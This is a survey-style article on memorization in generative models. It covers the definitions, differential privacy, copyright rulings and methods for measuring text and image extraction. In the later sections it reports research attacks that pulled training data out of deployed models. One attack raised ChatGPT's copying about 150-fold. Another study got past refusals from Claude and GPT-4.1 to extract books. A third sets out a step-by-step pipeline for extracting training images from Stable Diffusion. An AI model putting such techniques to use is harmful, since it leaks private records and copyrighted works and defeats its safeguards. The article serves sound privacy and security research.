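# Memorization in generative models of images, text and tables

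## What memorization is, and how the three kinds of generator work

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as sentences, pictures or rows of a table, and then produces more of the same kind. Most of its output is new, but some of it is copied from the training examples. A model memorizes a training example when it retains more about that example than it would have learned from the others alone. This becomes visible when the model reproduces the example.

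ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, as Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. When given only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a portrait almost identical to a photograph in its training set. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published both images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023).

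When a table generator outputs a row that exactly matches a training row, the match is good evidence of memorization only if it is unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its patient records, including one for an 83-year-old woman with Fabry disease who stayed 41 days and was billed €18,206. If the generator outputs a row with exactly those values, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. An exact match to the record of a 35-year-old man with a broken wrist who went home the same day would not be good evidence. Hospitals see such patients every week, so a generator trained without his record could easily produce the same row.

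### A counterfactual definition

The way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change if the example had been missing from the training set. Vitaly Feldman made this precise for classifiers, models that assign labels, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Take a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Feldman's memorization score is

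$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S\setminus i$ is the training set without the example. The probabilities run over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, because the other cats suffice to label it. A strange or mislabelled photograph can score close to one. For a generator, replace "labels the example correctly" with "outputs the example". The woman with Fabry disease then gets a high score and the man with the broken wrist gets roughly none.

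Feldman also argued that learning well can require some memorization. Real data have a long tail of rare kinds, many of which appear only once or twice in a training set. A learner cannot distinguish a lone example that is noise from one that represents a kind that will appear again, so fitting such examples may be necessary for the best accuracy on new data. This result is about classifiers and relies on assumptions about the tail, so it doesn't imply that a generator must reproduce its rare training examples.

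Under this definition, removing an example has to mean removing every copy of it, including near-copies. If a poem occurs 500 times in a training set, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so the score is near zero even though the model can reproduce the poem in full.

Measuring the score directly also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many models with the example and many without it. Researchers do this with small models but rarely can with large ones. Instead, they usually use a held-out control, which is real data from the same source that the model never saw. Running the same test on the control shows what score chance and shared patterns produce.

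Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a clean example of such a control in *FictionalQA*. They had a language model write documents about invented events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts, and then mixed some of those documents into the further training of Llama and Gemma models, at about 5% of each batch. They tested whether a model, given the start of a document, would complete its last 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) exactly. The models learned to do so for the documents they trained on. The rate stayed near zero throughout for held-out documents about the same events in the same styles, so training on those events and styles was not enough for a model to produce the exact wording of a document it had not seen.

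Kirchenbauer and colleagues use "memorization" more broadly than the definition above. They call it factual memorization when a model can answer questions about what a document said, and stylistic memorization when it picks up only the document's style. Under the counterfactual definition, these count only to the extent that they depend on that particular document. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, the model would still learn it with any one of them removed.

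Memorization is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. Overfitting is a property of the whole model, and means that it performs better, on average, on its training data than on new data. Because this gap is an average, a model with almost no gap may still have retained a few dozen examples word for word.

Membership inference is a test, run from outside, that tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. A simple version checks whether the model fits the example suspiciously well. Such tests look for traces of memorization, but the traces can be faint, and a test can succeed on a record that the model would never output. A test can also appear to succeed without detecting memorization at all. If every member of the training set dates from 2022 and every non-member from 2024, a test that only recognizes the year will look like a powerful attack.

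### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the training text more probable by minimizing the sum of $-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. To generate text, the program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

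This procedure produces a copy when the opening of a passage makes each following token nearly certain. It does not look up a stored document. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Long verbatim copies are strong evidence of memorization because ordinary fluency is not enough to produce them.

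### Diffusion models and guidance

A diffusion model is a generator trained to remove noise from data, and it creates samples by denoising random noise step by step. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, set out the standard version. A fixed forward process takes a training image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps. Step $t$ shrinks the previous image by a factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine, so that training can jump straight to any noise level:

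$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

When $t$ is small, $x_t$ is a slightly grainy photograph. By $t=T$ almost nothing of the photograph remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise draws and steps:

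$$L=\mathbb E_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image, because rearranging the noising equation gives either one from the other. To generate an image, the model reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting part of the noise it predicts until a picture is left.

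Text-to-image models also take the prompt $y$ as input. An encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network receives through attention layers as it denoises, so the prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it denoises a compressed representation of the image and then decodes the result into pixels.

Left to itself, such a model follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens a prompt's effect by amplifying the difference between prompted and unprompted noise predictions. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the prompt is left blank for a share of the images, so that one network learns to predict with and without it. At each step of generation the sampler then computes both predictions and combines them:

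$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. Setting $w=1$ gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution. If a prompt has become tied to one training image, this term pulls the output towards that image, and guidance multiplies the pull by $w$.

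### Tables and their generators

A table here means a set of records with the same columns, some numerical (age, income) and some categorical (occupation, diagnosis). Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* that tables, unlike images and text, are not made of uniform units such as pixels or tokens. The value 10 may be an age in one column and a rating in the next. Numerical columns are often skewed or have several peaks, and one category may dominate a column while others barely occur. Some columns depend on each other, but many don't, and values may be missing. Tables also tend to be small, especially in medicine and finance, where records are hard to collect.

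A generator has to respect all of this at once, and the failures can be comic: Shi and colleagues mention negative ages and married children. The generators that recur in research on memorization are these:

- **CTGAN** (2019) is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces rows while a second learns to tell them from real ones. It conditions on a chosen category during training so that rare categories get enough practice.
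- **TVAE** (2019), from the same researchers, is a variational autoencoder: it compresses each row into a short random code and learns to decode such codes back into rows.
- **TabDDPM** (2022) is a diffusion model that adds Gaussian noise to the numerical columns and randomly switches the values of the categorical ones.
- **TabSyn** (2023) first encodes each row, whatever its column types, as a set of continuous numbers, and runs the diffusion on those.
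- **TabDiff** (2024) runs one diffusion process over both types of column, masking categorical values, with a noise schedule learned for each column.
- **Language models fine-tuned on rows** treat a record as a sentence, such as "age is 39, occupation is clerk", and generate new records as text. GReaT (2022) is the best-known example.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the counterfactual question into a guarantee. Let $M$ be a randomized training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in a single record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $R$ of possible results,

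$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta.$$

In words, adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The guarantee holds for every record, however unusual, and covers everything anyone later does with the trained model.

The strength of the guarantee depends on epsilon. If a model trained without the Fabry patient would output her row with a probability of one in a million, then, ignoring $\delta$, including her can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million with $\varepsilon=1$. With $\varepsilon=8$ the limit is about 3 in a thousand, which is weak protection if the hospital publishes 100,000 rows. These are worst-case limits, and the real leak may be far smaller. The guarantee comes from noise added during training, which reduces quality.

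### Privacy, copyright and the courts

In a table of people, a copied row is a real person's record. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the sharing of such records, and Shi and colleagues cite these restrictions as one reason for making synthetic tables. A generator that reproduces real patients' records defeats that purpose. With text, images and music, disputes are mostly about copyright, and courts have had to decide whether a model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on.

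Munich Regional Court I held that it can. The German music collecting society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled that copyright law permitted neither storing the lyrics in the model's parameters nor reproducing them in its output, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. Copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, but the court declined to extend it to copies inside a model. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that doing so would have left rightsholders unpaid for a risk that came entirely from OpenAI's side. The OpenAI case was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

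The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a judgment against the music generator Suno. *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (LG München I, 2026) bars Suno from reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them as parameters in a model. The Freelance reported in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court reasoned that a model holds a copy if the original can be extracted from it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail.

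The High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite result in 2025, when it ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. On the evidence, the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The two rulings conflict less than The Freelance suggests when it calls the Munich ruling a direct contradiction of this one. Getty never claimed that the model stored copies, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in Britain would have been an infringement. So the London court did not have to weigh the kind of extraction evidence that persuaded the judges in Munich. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the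 meaning of "infringing copy", a point she called "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* records.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. According to the court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on the articles, and training is not an "online use" of them. Szpunar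 still discussed training, and took the view that using protected works for it involves acts of reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges follow his recommendation, they will rule only on the chatbot's live retrieval of articles and the answers built on it.

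## Measuring verbatim copying in language models

In the standard test for verbatim copying, a tester takes 100 tokens from a passage in the training set, prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix, about 38 English words), and has it generate 50 more. If these exactly match the remaining 50 tokens (the suffix), the passage counts as extracted. Repeating the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction rate, which AI companies often publish when they release a model.

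An exact match of 50 tokens is unlikely to be a coincidence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for chance overlaps between a large training set and news articles too recent to be in it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

Most versions of the test use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt then always gives the same continuation, so each prompt needs to be tried only once.

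### What counts as extractable

The usual formal definition comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Under this definition, a model $f$ has an extractable string $s$, given $k$ tokens of context, if some $k$-token string $c$ meets two conditions:

- $c$ followed by $s$ occurs in the training data, and
- $f$ produces $s$ when prompted with $c$ under greedy decoding.

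Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a string "k-extractible" if the model produces it when prompted with the $k$ tokens that precede it, and sets $k$ to 32. It also scores each continuation by the fraction of tokens that are correct, so 24 of 32 scores 0.75, but only a score of 1 counts as memorized.

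The measured amount of copying depends heavily on the length of the prefix. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-Neo family, whose training set, the Pile, is public. With 50 tokens of context, 33% of their test sequences were extractable, and with 450 tokens, 65% were. These percentages are too high for the Pile as a whole, because the researchers over-sampled text that occurs many times in it. But the increase shows that a failed test is weak evidence that the model has not memorized a passage, since a longer prefix might have produced it.

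Prompting with training text also gives the tester an advantage over an outsider. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of memorization. A passage is *discoverably* memorized if the model completes it from its true prefix, and *extractably* memorized if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that produces it.

Both definitions give a yes or a no, and greedy decoding can make the answer misleading. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model wrote a different one and diverged from the passage. If it had written the correct token there, it would have reproduced the rest. Most deployed chatbots pick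 tokens partly at random instead. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures this chance directly. For a training sequence $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, it is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

A sequence is $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent samples from the same prefix produce the exact suffix at least once with probability $p$ or more. A single sample misses with probability $1-p_z$, and $n$ samples all miss with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. The condition is therefore

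$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

The earlier model, which gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, has about a 0.5% chance of writing 50 tokens correctly in a single sample. The chance that at least one of a hundred samples is correct is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 40%, and a thousand samples almost always include a correct one. The table compares this case with the Pythia example and with a chance of one in a thousand.

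| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 580 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The tester can run this test without drawing all these samples, by feeding the model the whole passage once and multiplying the probabilities it gives each correct token. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the results agreed with the formula. They leave the choice of $n$ and $p$ open because the acceptable risk depends on the content. A credit card number that appears once in a thousand attempts is still a serious leak, because a thief can check which of the thousand numbers works.

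The same definition works for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several denoising steps. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes $p_z$ by multiplying together the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In the first large demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) recovered memorized text from GPT-2 using only the model's outputs. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers generated a large amount of text with it and selected 1,800 samples that were unusually predictable for the model. Web searches, followed by a check against OpenAI's copy of the training data, confirmed that 604 of them were memorized. Most were news, log files, licences and similar boilerplate, but 46 samples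 named individual people outside the news and 32 contained contact details.

Some of this text was rare. One random string of 87 characters appeared in only one training document, which repeated it ten times. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues call a string *k-eidetic memorized* if a prompt can extract it and it appears in at most $k$ training documents, so $k=1$ for this string. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, with a training loss only about 10% lower than its loss on new text. Many researchers had assumed that a model with so little overfitting would not leak its training data.

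They also noticed a flaw in their definition. A model prompted with "Repeat the following sentence" and then a sentence will usually repeat it, so any string would count as extractable. They dealt with this by using only short prompts, which left the general problem unsolved.

The 604 examples made up roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, while tests with true prefixes suggested that many models had memorized around 1% of theirs. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know why the two figures were so far apart. Prompting with real training text might be far more effective, or the attacks might already have been producing plenty of training text that nobody had time to verify by hand.

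Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and automatically searched the models' public training sets for matches. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to exact copies at least 50 tokens long. Each model produced more than 300,000 distinct copied sequences.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, initially copied less than any other model in the study, with only 0.02% of its output tokens belonging to such copies. Nasr and colleagues suspected that this was due to alignment training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant and teaches it to decline some requests. They then found an attack, specific to that version of ChatGPT, that made copying about 150 times as frequent. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. OpenAI's training data are secret,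 so they confirmed the matches against nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

So the low rate of copying under ordinary prompting reflected how the chatbot behaved, and was weak evidence of what its weights retained. Fine-tuning can also restore recall that alignment training had suppressed.

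### Copies with small changes

An exact-match test fails if the model changes one comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count such near-copies too. They measure the difference between two texts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The near-verbatim extraction risk is the total probability of all continuations within $\varepsilon$ edits of the true suffix:

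$$p_{z,\varepsilon}=\sum_{v\,:\,\text{dist}(v,\text{suffix})\le\varepsilon}\Pr(v\mid\text{prefix}).$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the exact-match probability again. The main experiments use $\varepsilon=5$, so up to five of the 50 tokens may need changing.

Computing the sum exactly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens of a 50-token suffix, even before counting insertions and deletions. Sampling can estimate the sum but is slow, and can take around 100,000 samples for one passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead adapt beam search, a method that extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones, in this case 20, after each token. They then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the true suffix. The total can miss some near-copies but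 never overstates the risk, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test would have recorded no extraction. The chance of producing text within five edits of the suffix was at least 71.6%.

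The same pattern holds across a large sample of passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles it had trained on. Greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61% of the passages. Probabilistic extraction, which counted a passage if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of generating it, raised this to 1.42%, and allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%. On 5,000 passages written after the model's training, all the rates stayed near zero. The loosest test therefore found about four times as much copying as the strictest, with few false positives.

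Many of the cases added by counting near-copies are copies by any ordinary standard. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 sequences were extractable from Llama 2 70B only when near-copies counted. For about 80% of these, the sampling method used could not produce the exact wording. The near-copies typically differed from the original by a space beside a dash or a variant spelling, which may come from different editions.

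### Whole books

Extraction rates average over a whole training set, but copyright disputes are about particular works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization book by book. The study tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training.

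Their procedure slides a 100-token window through a book ten characters at a time and computes the probability $p_z$ that the model generates each window's last 50 tokens (the suffix) given its first 50 (the prefix). A book's coverage at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix with $p_z\ge\tau$. At a threshold of 50%, coverage includes only text that the model would reproduce at least half the time when given the right prefix.

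| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, although the extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. The three models had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data, even though all three had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*. A company could therefore truthfully report a low average extraction rate for a model that contains entire novels.

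Coverage also differs between models of similar size. At a threshold of one in a thousand, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek's V1 67B. Some memorized text appears only with longer prefixes. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones.

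Every one of these tests supplied a fresh piece of the real text, so they do not show that someone could read the book from the model. But for *Harry Potter*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of chapter one and let it continue from its own output. When it stopped at the end of a chapter, they added the next chapter heading. The model regenerated the 304-page book almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

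Verbatim copying is harder to test for in commercial chatbots because they tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, their owners do not reveal the token probabilities, and filters may block copied text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each one a short opening from a book, then repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book.

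The researchers measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order, counting only almost unbroken passages with at least 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the researchers first had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

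These figures come from the best run the researchers found for each model, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models. The figure for GPT-4.1 is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is unclear how much of the rest it had memorized. The figure still amounts to about 3,200 words. *Harry Potter* is also unusual. The study covered 13 books old enough to be in the training data, and most runs recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, with more than 94% of four books recovered: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. By late November 2025, Claude's chat interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

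Ahmed and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training sets, so they infer memorization from the length of the copies, some of which ran to thousands of words, and from a control test. In the control, the same procedure failed at its first step on a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models.

### When a match is evidence of memorization

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models can complete text word for word even when their training data never contained it verbatim. Morris and colleagues made a similar case the same year. If they are right, a successful completion doesn't show that the model has memorized the passage, and the extraction studies may be counting something other than memorization.

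A capable model can predict some text without having seen the particular document it comes from. When Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on the Pile in 2022, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different set of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Its correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

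Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept that a match alone does not prove memorization. They show that the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, when asked to repeat a sentence, does so equally well for training text and new text. They also examine a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target sentence that makes the model produce it, and counts finding one as extraction. The method works on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take, but it works just as well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model they used, Llama 2 13B, was trained.

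Their answer is to run every extraction test on matched text that the model cannot have seen, and to let the results set the threshold. The controls should resemble the candidate passages in source, format and length. Suppose there are $N$ controls $W_1,\dots,W_N$, and the score of a passage is the probability that the model generates its suffix. A candidate $s$ then gets the value

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}.$$

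If three of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 4/5,001, or about 0.08%. An unseen candidate would be equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores, so it would rank this high only 0.08% of the time. A tester who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would therefore call the candidate memorized. That rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false positives.

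Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from 2024, after the cutoff. They first used greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes. The model completed 7.54% of the older passages, and the calibrated false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction would be expected even from unseen text. Studies that rely on short matches can overstate extraction in this way, including studies of language models that generate tables, where a whole record may be very short.

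With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the older passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04%. That rate came from a single match, which turned out to be in the training data. The longer test finds fewer matches, but they are much better evidence of memorization. The researchers also ran the tests using probabilities instead of greedy decoding, allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting false positives, the 50-token test detected memorization in 2.64% of passages and the 10-token test in only 1.06%.

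They reply to Liu and colleagues that some of the supposedly unseen text had near-copies in the training data. This reply fits the counterfactual definition of memorization, under which removing a text means removing its near-copies as well. A model that learned a speech from a slightly different transcript has still memorized the speech. In the earlier book study, for example, Microsoft's Phi 4 model could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although Microsoft did not train it on whole copyrighted books. These passages were quotations from well-known sources, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and the model had very likely seen them elsewhere.

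The objection still applies to claims about which document a memorized text came from, because extraction can show only that the model memorized the text. For example, extracting a famous quotation from a book isn't enough to prove that a company trained on a pirated copy, since the model could have learned the quotation from another source.

For a single book there is no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for instance, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. They removed older material that the newer book quotes, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the most predictable remaining passage. This standard is weaker than the Wikipedia test because it rests on one control book,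 has no guaranteed error rate, and assumes that an author's new prose is about as predictable as the old.

The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, so the earlier book study's cut-off of one in a thousand had been extremely cautious. At the new thresholds, the model had memorized 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. It had memorized practically none of the fourth book tested, *Killer Instinct*.

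But a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ will never appear in practice. A 95% chance of seeing it once would require about $3\times10^{21}$ samples, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage *extractably memorized* only if it clears the calibrated threshold and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3% for exact copies, or to at least 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed.

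## Measuring near-copies in image diffusion models

Testing for exact matches works for text but finds almost nothing in images. A 512 × 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, and a copy that looks perfect may differ slightly in nearly all of them. Saving a picture as a JPEG is enough to cause this. Researchers therefore measure how similar a generated image is to a training image and set a threshold for calling it a copy. The amount of copying they find depends heavily on the similarity measure and the threshold.

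### Pixel distance

The simplest measure compares two images pixel by pixel. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used the Euclidean distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the colour values of the two images and $d$ is the number of values. They count a training image as extracted if an attacker who does not have the image can get the model to generate one within 0.15 of it. For comparison, converting an image to a JPEG of medium quality moves it by about 0.02, and the generated portrait of Ann Graham Lotz was 0.031 from the original photograph. A generated picture of Barack Obama was more than 0.3 from every training image. It did not count as a copy, although anyone would recognize him.

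Pixel distance can be small between different images that share a plain background. Suppose two photographs have the same grey background but show different products, each covering the same 4% of the frame. If the colour values differ by 0.5 throughout that area, the distance is only $\sqrt{0.04\times0.25}=0.1$, so the two would pass as copies. When comparing generated images with each other, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues therefore divided each image into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles. If the product area lies inside one tile, it fills 64% of that tile, and the distance rises to $\sqrt{0.64\times0.25}=0.4$.

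### Extraction from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. The attack had four steps:

1. **Choosing prompts.** They looked for near-duplicates among 160 million training images, because models are far more likely to memorize images that occur many times. To make the search feasible, they reduced each image to 512 numbers with CLIP, a network that represents images and captions by their meaning. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
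2. **Generating.** They used each caption as a prompt 500 times, starting from different random noise each time, which gave 175 million images.
3. **Clustering.** Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so repeated outputs are suspicious. They linked any two images from the same prompt that were nearly identical by the tiled distance, and flagged the prompt if at least 10 of its 500 images were all linked to one another.
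4. **Checking.** They compared the flagged images with the training set.

This method recovered 94 training images within the 0.15 threshold. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye raised the total to 109. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

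The attack succeeded for about one caption in 3,200, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to work. The result proves that extraction is possible, but it does not measure how often ordinary users receive copies. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the extraction papers came from concern about privacy and security risks, such as a hospital releasing a model trained on patient data.

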